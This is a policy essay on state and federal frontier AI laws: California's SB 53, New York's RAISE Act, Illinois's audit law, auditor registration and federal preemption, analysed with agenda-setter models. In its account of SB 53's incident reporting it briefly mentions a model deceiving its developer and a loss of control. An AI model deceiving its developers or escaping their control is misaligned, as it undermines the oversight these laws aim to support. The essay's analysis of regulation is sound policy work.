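Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a small bill to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025). That vote is poor evidence of support for frontier regulation, because Wiener had not yet added the transparency requirements.

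Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley led Newsom's working group, which published the report by Bommasani and colleagues in June. The report called third-party risk assessment "essential", because developers alone cannot fully understand the harms of such a fast-spreading technology. It also noted a common concern in public comments that qualified assessors were few and lacked agreed standards.

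By July 8, Wiener had added safety protocols, reports on each new model and incident reporting to the bill, but no audit requirement. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, committee staff argued that this left out a central part of the working group's advice, and compared the lack of audits to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to require annual independent audits starting in 2030, to give auditing firms time to develop.

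This audit would have been much weaker than SB 1047's. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to judge, but would not have had to assess whether the protocol was good. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with all of the bill's duties, including reasonable care.

The July amendments strengthened the bill in other ways. Developers would have had to disclose the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, report the first time a model crossed one, and state whether they could shut their models down. Penalties rose in steps:

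- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, with thirty days to correct a first one;
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both;
- up to $1 million for a first violation that was both knowing and dangerous, and up to $10 million for a repeat.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill 10–0. On September 5, Wiener's amendments removed much of what he had added. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated September 11, lists thirteen ways he had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The amendments dropped the audits, raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also took away the Attorney General's power to update by regulation which developers the law covered, and gave the Department of Technology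 only the power to recommend changes. The July text made public companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The amendments replaced these with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The list of reportable incidents shrank too. The July text required developers to report any theft of model weights, but the September text required a report only if the theft led to death or injury. It also removed loss of control that damaged property but hurt nobody, and the first crossing of a danger threshold. A model's deception of its developer now counted only if it materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers also no longer had to explain why they had decided to release a model or disclose whether they could shut it down, two changes that staff did not list separately.

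The best-known change, the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, lowered the limit only for developers that repeatedly and knowingly created serious danger. For a first knowing and dangerous violation, the limit stayed at $1 million. For a harmless mistake, it rose from $10,000 to $1 million and the thirty-day grace period disappeared, though the penalty must still reflect the severity of the violation. The September text also added "comply with" to the duty to write, implement and publish a framework, which made it harder for a company to argue that publication was enough.

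When staff wrote their analysis, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Chamber of Progress's letter was out of date, since it attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that staff named as a supporter.

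The Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 on September 12. The Senate's analysts recorded the vote that night as 45–7, without a roll call. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 ayes, probably because members added their votes afterwards. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on September 13 by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

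### What survived

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, secures model weights and uses outside assessors. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Committee staff described the bill as requiring companies to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

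| Provision | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety document | Protocol, which the developer must follow | Framework, which a large developer must follow | Kept |
| Public computing cluster | Plan for CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute | Kept |
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Weakened |
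| Updating the compute threshold | Agency regulation | Recommendation to the legislature | Weakened |
| Cybersecurity | Adopt reasonable protections | Describe practices in the framework | Weakened |
| Testing before release | Assess critical harm and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Summarise the assessments that the framework calls for | Weakened |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Weakened |
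| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Weakened |
| Maximum penalty | 10 or 30 percent of computing costs, for harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, with or without harm | Weakened |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Dropped |
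| Annual independent audit | From 2026 | No | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Duties on computing clusters | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | New |
| Regular summaries of internal-use risks | No | Yes, confidential | New |
| Incident reports from the public | No | Yes | New |
| Override of local rules | No | Yes | New |

California dropped mostly rules about developers' conduct and kept or added mostly rules about information. The idea of a duty of care now appears only in SB 53's findings, where the legislature states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law does not require them to take it.

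### Whether Newsom would have signed more

One reading of this history is that SB 53 was the strongest bill Newsom would sign, and the votes support it. Both houses had already passed the far stronger SB 1047. The Senate vote was 30–9 for that bill and 29–8 for the final SB 53, so weakening the bill gained almost nothing there. The obstacle in 2024 was Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 even after Wiener softened it substantially that summer, and he was still governor in 2025. An author who expected another veto had good reason to build the next bill from the recommendations of Newsom's own working group.

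On the other reading, the sponsors and the industry settled for less than they could have had. The best evidence for this is the staff's explanation of the September cuts, which refers to opponents' concerns and not to Newsom's. The clearest example is the audit, which would not have started for more than four years, would have tested companies only against their own promises, and followed the working group's advice. Newsom, who wanted "severe consequences" and better evidence, had no obvious reason to veto the bill over it. To reassure legislators, the sponsors described SB 53's requirements as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which also suggests how little the companies had to concede.

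But if Wiener traded the audit for the industry's consent, as this second reading suggests, he got little in return, because the main trade groups were still on record against the bill a week later. He may have wanted something else from them, such as less pressure on Newsom to veto it. In that case both readings are partly right. Opponents who could not defeat the bill in the legislature could still win concessions because they might persuade the governor to veto it, and Wiener would then have been guarding against that risk without knowing exactly what Newsom would accept.

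The evidence is fairly strong that Newsom would have rejected another bill like SB 1047, with its duty of care, release ban and new state board. The evidence is much weaker that he would have rejected SB 53 with a 2030 audit requirement. So without SB 53, the whole SB 1047 package probably still had a low chance of becoming law, and an audit requirement alone had a considerably higher one. If SB 53 has crowded out anything in California, it is most likely an audit requirement. Records of what Newsom's office told Wiener in August and September 2025 might settle what he would have signed, and so would an audit bill reaching his desk.

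## How one law changes the next negotiation

A governor who receives a bill compares it with whatever law will stay in force after a veto. When SB 53 reached Newsom, California had no frontier law. The next bill has to improve on SB 53, so he might now veto an audit requirement he would have signed in 2025. Political scientists have a simple model of this effect, and later laws in New York, Illinois and California help test it.

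### The agenda-setter model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal studied communities that vote on public spending. A school board proposes a budget, and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to the status quo, a fallback level usually set by law. Because nobody else can make a proposal, voters can't hold out for the budget they want most.

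Suppose most voters want to spend $6 million on schools. They might approve a school board's $10 million budget if rejecting it would close the schools, but they would probably refuse if rejecting it would leave spending at $5 million. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that while the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it can only help the board get a bigger budget. Once the fallback reaches that level, the board can't get any increase. They drew the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if the board can levy some tax without asking them, because the threat of closing the schools is then weaker.

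In frontier AI regulation, the legislature takes the place of the board, and the governor that of the voters. The governor is a "veto player", someone who must consent to a change. Suppose we rate laws from 0, for no law, to 10, for the strictest law anyone proposes, and the governor prefers laws closer to an ideal level, *g*. Let *s* be the rating of the current law. If *s* is below *g*, the governor will accept any increase up to 2*g* − *s*, which is as far above the ideal as the current law is below it.

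Suppose a governor starts with no law, rejects a bill rated 7 and signs one rated 3. Since *s* is 0, the limit is 2*g*. The limit must be below 7 for the governor to reject the first bill and at least 3 to sign the second, so the governor's ideal is at least 1.5 but below 3.5. Newsom's decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53 fit this pattern, though the ratings are invented.

Once the law rated 3 is in force, the limit falls to 2*g* − 3. Even a governor with an ideal just under 3.5 will refuse anything rated 4 or more, and one with an ideal below 3 would prefer a weaker law.

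A weak law could have crowded out an audit requirement in California. Suppose the audit that Wiener dropped would have raised SB 53's strength from 3 to 4. A governor whose ideal strength was 2 or more would have signed the stronger version in 2025, when the alternative was no law. A year later, the same governor would veto a bill adding the audit, even though the resulting law would be the same as that stronger version.

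Now suppose a frightening incident moves the governor's ideal to 6. The limit becomes 2 × 6 − 3 = 9, so almost anything can pass. With no earlier law, the limit would have been 12, beyond the end of the scale. Each point of existing law lowers the limit by one point, while each point added to the governor's ideal raises it by two. An event that changes a governor's mind can therefore easily outweigh the effect of an earlier weak law.

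The result also depends on who makes the final offer. Suppose a governor whose ideal is 3.4 makes that offer to a legislature whose ideal is 8. The legislature prefers 3.4 both to no law and to a law rated 3, so the governor gets 3.4 with or without the earlier law. In this model, a weak law crowds out a stronger one only if the reformers make the final offer, because the weak law removes their threat to leave the governor with no law at all.

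In the model, legislators know exactly what the governor will accept, but SB 1047's supporters evidently didn't, unless they were content to see it vetoed. The model also puts everything on one scale, whereas a real bill can add an audit and give the companies something else in return.

### Taking less now to get more later

Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) added an election followed by a second round. The law that passes in the first round becomes the fallback in the second, and nobody knows in advance who will write the bills or hold the veto after the election. The paper shows when someone who wants a big change should take everything the current veto player will allow, and when they should take less.

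The table below applies their reasoning to the 0-to-10 scale. The current governor's ideal is 3, but he or she would sign anything up to 6. The last three columns show which law the state has after the election.

| First law | Next governor wants 6, reformers write the bill | Next governor wants 2, reformers write the bill | Next governor wants 2, opponents write the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 0 |
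| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the next governor wants a law rated 6, reformers who already got a 6 have no leverage to strengthen it, while those who settled for a 3 can get a 9. If the next governor wants a 2 and reformers still write the bills, the two sides deadlock over any change to a 3 or a 6, so reformers do best by taking the 6 at the start. If opponents write the bills, they can get a 6 fully repealed, because a governor who wants a 2 prefers repeal to a 6. They can only lower a 3 to a 1.

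Reformers have two reasons to accept a weaker law at first. They may expect a sympathetic governor who will accept much more later, or they may fear that a hostile government would use a strict law's unpopularity to repeal it. If they expect deadlock, they have a reason to get as much as possible now.

Buisseret and Bernhardt show that holding back in the hope of a more sympathetic veto player makes sense only under fairly demanding conditions. Suppose a sympathetic successor's ideal policy lies 40 percent of the way from the current centrist veto player's ideal to the reformers'. Reformers who are likely to keep control of the agenda should then stop short of the centrist's ideal only if a sympathetic successor is at least five times as likely as a hostile one, they are confident enough that they will still be writing the bills, and they care enough about the future.

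The same reasoning can lead opponents of reform to propose some reform themselves. Buisseret and Bernhardt's example is the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament. In 1958 a Conservative government let people without inherited titles join it for life. Labour, which wanted to go further, bitterly opposed the bill, and Hugh Gaitskell complained that it gave the chamber a "slightly more respectable appearance" while leaving its powers unchanged. Forty years later the Conservative politician Andrew Tyrie credited such reforms with saving the Lords from abolition. An AI company that expects public opinion to turn against it could have a similar reason to support a disclosure law early.

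The table is fairly reassuring about SB 53 for California's reformers in 2025. If a much more sympathetic governor takes over, having a law rated 3 leaves them one point worse off than if they had waited, and they get some protection in the meantime. But Buisseret and Bernhardt assume that today's law doesn't affect who holds power later or what those people want. Their model therefore leaves out the possibility that a weak law makes voters complacent or that its disclosures alarm them.

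### New York's ready-made counter-offer

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, wanted a stronger law than California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

In December, Governor Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its entire text replaced by language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and start-ups had been asking for a bill closer to California's. A source quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling".

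New York governors can rewrite a bill in this way through a "chapter amendment", an agreement under which the governor signs the bill and the legislature changes it in the next session. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, note that Hochul has often used this process instead of a veto. It let her make an offer that legislators had to accept or reject. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the bill would have died if she had done nothing by the end of the year.

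Hochul at first treated her text as a best offer, but legislators would not accept it. The two sides reached a deal in time for her to sign the act on December 19. She called the changes "certain clarifications" in her signing memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table draws mainly on a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

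| Provision | Legislature's RAISE Act | SB 53, the basis of Hochul's offer | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes, according to Cooley | No | No |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $5 million in computing costs for one frontier model and $100 million in total | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
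| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Usual incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ownership statement and fee | No | No | Yes |
| Regulator's power to write rules | Not listed by Cooley | No similar power | Broad |
| Special whistleblower section | Yes, according to Cooley | Yes | No |

Cooley describes an annual third-party compliance audit, but Andrews mentions only annual safety reviews. The release ban is the better example of a strong rule that New York lost, because accounts of it don't conflict.

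The legislators won some improvements on Hochul's offer. Her text would have given companies fifteen days to report an incident, and required a report only if the incident had definitely happened. Companies now have 72 hours, and must also report if they reasonably believe an incident has happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes two smaller changes to the requirements for published frameworks. Developers must explain how they "handle" risks, where SB 53 uses the word "approach", and the explanation must be detailed.

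The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may matter more. It can write rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could strengthen some duties without passing another statute. California gave no similar power to the agency that administers SB 53. But everything the New York legislators won back concerns information and supervision, and none of it would let the state stop the release of a model.

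Bores thought the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry had been claiming. New York did go further than California on reporting deadlines and repeat penalties, but it ended up exactly where California had on the rules that would have constrained what companies may release.

### Whether SB 53 weakened the New York law

California's SB 53 did not change New York's status quo. If Hochul had vetoed the RAISE Act, New York would have had no frontier law, with or without SB 53. Under the simplest version of the agenda-setter model, then, SB 53 should not have made her less willing to sign a strict bill.

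SB 53 gave Hochul a ready counter-offer. It was a complete text that another large Democratic state had enacted and that the same companies would soon have to follow. She could propose it without having to defend her own weaker draft, and present the result as agreement between two leading technology states. In her signing statement, she called it a "unified benchmark".

SB 53 may also have slightly reduced what New York would lose from a veto. Companies must publish their SB 53 frameworks online, where New Yorkers can read them too, so New York would still have had some of the benefit of California's law even without a law of its own.

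Whether this counts as crowding out depends on what Hochul would have done without SB 53. If she would have signed something close to the legislature's bill, New York lost its release ban because of SB 53. If she would have vetoed the bill, SB 53 helped New York get a law at all. If she would have written her own weak amendments, SB 53 changed little except the wording.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that Hochul would have resisted a strict bill anyway. The American Prospect reported that the venture capitalist Ron Conway had opposed the RAISE Act for months, and that he and the industry association Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for her. Supporters of the bill had also raised money for her, so the donations alone don't explain her choice. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar release ban in 2024, when no state had a weaker frontier law to copy. Hochul also often amends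 bills, so it is plausible that she would have written her own version.

On December 8, a prediction market gave the RAISE Act an 80 percent chance of becoming law, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* (2025). The market would also have paid out on a heavily weakened version, so those odds show that traders thought a complete veto unlikely, but they are little evidence about the release ban's chances.

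The release ban probably had little chance with or without SB 53. SB 53 more plausibly led New York to drop some smaller provisions, such as the test based on computing costs. The sponsors preferred that test because it would have reached well-funded start-ups and Chinese developers with low revenues. Hochul's near-copy of SB 53 used California's revenue test instead. If she had needed to draft her own amendments, she would have had less reason to replace the computing-cost test.

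### Illinois keeps the template and adds an audit

Illinois shows that a state can copy California's SB 53 and still go further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) keeps SB 53's main definitions and thresholds, but it also requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

The auditor must check whether the developer is complying with the act and assess its internal controls. The auditor's report must explain any departure from the act and recommend improvements. Within thirty days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Levi and colleagues note that failing to commission the audit can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

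The Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 and the House by 110–0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), although OpenAI had earlier opposed SB 1047. Several trade groups opposed SB 315.

Pritzker and Hochul both started without a frontier law in their states, and both could copy the text of California's SB 53. In New York, SB 53 became the basis for weakening a bill, while Illinois legislators treated it as a starting point. Its existence alone can't explain both results. Pritzker may have wanted a stricter law than Hochul did, or the support of two leading developers may have made it safer for him to sign an audit requirement.

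SB 53 could still have helped Illinois. Once the companies had to follow most of the template in California, SB 315 mainly added the audit and some reporting duties. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that aligned laws in the three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel". A company that wants similar laws everywhere might accept an audit in exchange for keeping the rest of the template. But Illinois lawmakers were considering annual audits before SB 53 became law, so they did not get the idea from California.

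The audit is also close to the one Wiener dropped from SB 53. Illinois passed its version less than a year later, and its audits will start two years earlier than his would have. Because the two laws cover largely the same developers and the reports will be public, Californians will get some of the scrutiny their own law lacks.

The audit is still modest. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to assess the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release. On the 0-to-10 scale, SB 315 might be a 4, still well below SB 1047.

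Like California, Illinois lets companies follow an approved federal standard for some purposes. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the standard must require audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's own, so companies can't use it to get a weaker audit.

### Whether there is anyone to do the audits

The main argument against SB 315 was that companies can't hire auditors who don't yet exist. TechNet's representative told legislators in May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (Bramwell, 2026) says more bluntly that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist".

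*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls this argument weak. Companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and a legal requirement gives firms a reason to train people and develop methods. Auditors also don't have to decide whether a model is safe, which is the hardest scientific problem. They check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which is closer to ordinary auditing.

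There is some precedent for an audit requirement creating a supply of auditors. After New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of automated hiring tools, a number of firms began to offer them. The committee analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) cites this as evidence that an auditing industry already exists. But checking a hiring tool for bias is very different from checking how a laboratory secures its model weights or tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, so the existence of these firms doesn't show that anyone is ready to audit a frontier developer.

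An audit can also fail because the framework is too vague. The NYU centre quotes one company's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find a company in breach of that sentence. SB 315 requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier safety, but expertise can't make a vague promise checkable. Vagueness is a stronger objection to the Illinois audit than the shortage of auditors, which should ease with time.

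### California registers auditors but does not require audits

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires any AI developer to undergo an audit, although some coverage made them sound like a version of the Illinois law. For example, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements".

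SB 813 lets California recognise qualified auditors, which it calls "independent verification organisations". By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and application rules, and decide how it will suspend or remove an organisation that falls short. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. A recognised auditor may charge the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

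The agency must also convene standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each recognised organisation will report annually on its methods and changes to its funding. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require a developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

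AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors. The agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must follow several rules meant to keep them honest:

- they may not have a financial or business interest that would impair their independence, apart from a reasonable fee;
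- they may not audit work that they did for the company themselves;
- they may not assign anyone who had a major role in the audited work as the company's employee in the past year;
- they must state what they could not check, and keep their evidence for at least ten years.

From 2029, a developer that wants an outside firm to check its compliance with SB 53 will have to use a registered auditor, but it can also choose not to be audited. The first Illinois audits are due to start a year before California's registration rule takes effect.

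The Assembly passed AB 1405 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August (FastDemocracy, *AB 1405*, 2025). Two weeks earlier, the Business Software Alliance (2025) had written to the chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee to oppose it. SB 813 began as a more ambitious plan to have state-approved bodies certify AI models and to give developers some protection from lawsuits. A later version would have created a state AI safety commission. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that McNerney dropped both ideas before the bill passed.

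The agenda-setter model fits this outcome quite well. Under it, a governor who had signed a law rated 3 should refuse a 4, and the next two laws Newsom signed on the subject added no audit duty for developers. But the outcome would also make sense if legislators had decided to train and register auditors before requiring companies to use them. Wiener's draft of SB 53 had delayed its audits for the same reason.

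AB 1405's history weakens the claim that SB 53 blocked further progress on audits, because the bill stalled before SB 53 became law and passed afterwards. The two new laws could also make a later requirement easier to pass, because opponents would find it harder to argue that there are no qualified auditors or standards. In the model, this would raise the governor's ideal, which could more than offset SB 53's effect on the limit. But the laws could equally let opponents argue that California already has an auditing law.

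### What happened before July 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of an incident in July 2026 complicates the comparison, because an alarming event could lead to stronger rules regardless of which laws were already in force. The dates help separate the incident's influence from that of the existing laws.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The California Assembly passes AB 1405, and New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
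| August 29, 2025 | A California Senate committee holds AB 1405 |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act after agreeing to rewrite it |
| January 27, 2026 | The California Senate passes SB 813 |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act amendments |
| June 26, 2026 | Illinois legislators send SB 315 to Pritzker |
| July 2026 | Pritzker signs SB 315 on July 6; OpenAI discloses an incident during the month |
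| August 30, 2026 | The California Assembly passes SB 813, and the Senate accepts its changes |
| September 9, 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |

Illinois legislators finished their audit requirement before July, so OpenAI's disclosure can't explain why they passed it. New York had also reached its deal by then. These two states are therefore cleaner evidence of how SB 53 affected later negotiations.

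California is harder to interpret. SB 813 passed the Senate 31–7 in January, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026), so the idea of state-recognised auditors predates the July incident. In late August the Assembly passed the bill 67–6, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows, and the Senate then accepted the final text 37–0. Newsom mentioned "recent incidents" when he signed it. The incident may have won over the seven senators who had voted no, but so may the removal of the proposed commission.

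If the July disclosure had moved Newsom's ideal as far as the incident in the model does, he would have signed a compulsory audit in September, but neither bill gave him the chance. Legislators had only a few weeks to make a voluntary scheme mandatory before their session ended on August 31. Their next opportunity is the 2027 session, when California will have a new governor.

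## Federal preemption: when a minimum becomes a legal maximum

Congress could settle the audit question before California's legislators return to it. Valid federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, so a federal statute could cancel SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit requirement, and bar every state from passing anything stronger. California can influence New York's laws but can't override them. A modest federal law is therefore a bigger risk for reformers than the same law in California.

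### How federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, Congress bars states from regulating a subject by saying so in a statute. Even without such a clause, a court sets aside a state law under conflict preemption if nobody could obey both it and federal law, or if it seriously obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if a federal statute required developers to keep incident reports secret and a state required them to publish the reports, the state requirement would be preempted.

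A state law doesn't conflict with a federal one just by being stricter. If federal law gives developers fifteen days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, a developer that reports within 72 hours obeys both. A federal minimum with no preemption clause therefore usually leaves states free to set stricter rules. But if Congress chose fifteen days to guarantee companies time to investigate, a court could find that New York's deadline interferes with that purpose and is therefore preempted.

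The law professor William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that a federal ceiling set too low is harder to correct than a floor set too low. States can add to a floor, and their experience may show Congress its mistake, but only Congress may correct a ceiling. He also thought ceilings distort politics, because an interest group has to win only once, before one legislature or agency.

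California's legislators don't object to ceilings in principle. Because SB 53 overrides local rules, San Francisco can't require the audits that Sacramento dropped.

### Reading a preemption clause

Sponsors often describe a bill as a "national standard", which could mean a floor or a ceiling. Readers can tell which only by checking the preemption clause, its scope, the savings clause and any expiry date.

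Small differences in the wording of a preemption clause can change which state laws it blocks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, compares three versions. The broadest, a ban on state laws "relating to" AI, would reach any law connected to AI. The narrowest, a ban on laws that "expressly regulate" AI, would reach only those that name it in their text. He places "specifically regulating", the phrase in a June 2026 draft, between the two, and expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice.

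In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the ban effectively did so. By the same reasoning, if a company could obey a state chatbot law only by retraining its model, a court might treat it as a law about AI development, whatever the state called it.

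Anyone assessing a bill should compare the scope of its preemption clause with the federal duties, because if Congress bars states from regulating a subject but regulates only part of it, nobody regulates the rest. They should also read the savings clause carefully. A bill sets a floor only if it preserves stricter state laws on the same subject. It can preserve many other state laws, such as those on fraud, civil rights and child safety, and still set a ceiling for frontier AI.

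If the ban on state laws expires while the federal duties continue, those duties change from a legal maximum to a minimum that states can exceed. If the ban takes effect immediately but the federal duties start a year later, neither the banned state laws nor the federal duties apply to developers during that year.

### A ceiling for spam and a floor for medical records

In September 2003, California enacted a law that would have banned commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it or already did business with the sender. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message. Before the law took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which let companies send such email until the recipient asked them to stop and gave ordinary recipients no right to sue.

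The federal CAN-SPAM Act overrode state laws that expressly regulated commercial email, except where they prohibited falsehood or deception. A California law requiring senders to get recipients' consent was due to take effect on the same day as the federal act, January 1, 2004, so most of it never did. Californians could still sue over deceptive messages, but more than twenty years later Congress has not adopted a consent requirement.

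CAN-SPAM is an unusually clear case of crowding out. In most cases, we have to estimate the chance that lawmakers would have adopted the stricter rule, but here California, the most populous state, had already adopted it. Congress then set a weaker national rule and left it unchanged. We can't be as sure that California's rule would have reduced spam, since many spammers ignored the law or worked from abroad.

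Congress instead let states set stricter rules on medical privacy. Federal rules issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) govern how hospitals, insurers and others may use patients' records. These rules override contrary state laws, except those that protect privacy more strictly.

States have used that freedom. California lets patients sue over some disclosures of their records, a right that HIPAA doesn't give them. In 2011 Texas passed a law that covers many businesses outside HIPAA. A hospital group working in several states therefore has to compare each state's provisions with the federal ones to see which is stricter. That is a real burden, though national health companies have managed it for more than twenty years.

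Both federal laws had modest requirements. For reformers, the difference was how each law treated stricter state laws, which a few lines of its text determined.

### Preemption with no federal rules in return

In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have blocked most state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety duties. It covered state laws that restricted or regulated AI models and systems, but exempted those that made AI easier to use. Its supporters first proposed a ten-year moratorium, then offered five years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later.

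President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

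An executive order can't repeal or suspend a state law. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, a statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under authority from Congress. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that existing law forbids what a state has done, for instance because the state has unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. Threats to withhold federal money also depend on Congress, which decides what conditions officials may attach to it.

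The order didn't stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act eight days later or Pritzker from signing Illinois's audit requirement the following July. It may have discouraged other states from introducing bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that offered substantial federal rules in exchange for preemption. According to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors licensed by a federal agency. The auditors would have judged whether a framework was adequate, a judgment the Illinois law doesn't require.

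In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. It would have exempted general laws, common-law claims such as negligence suits, and laws about how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling".

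Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Its definition of development included training a model, evaluating it, and deciding before release whether it was safe enough, which covers most of what SB 1047 would have regulated. Bullock also expected the draft to displace other laws, such as a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He worried even more that it would block laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks became harder to deny.

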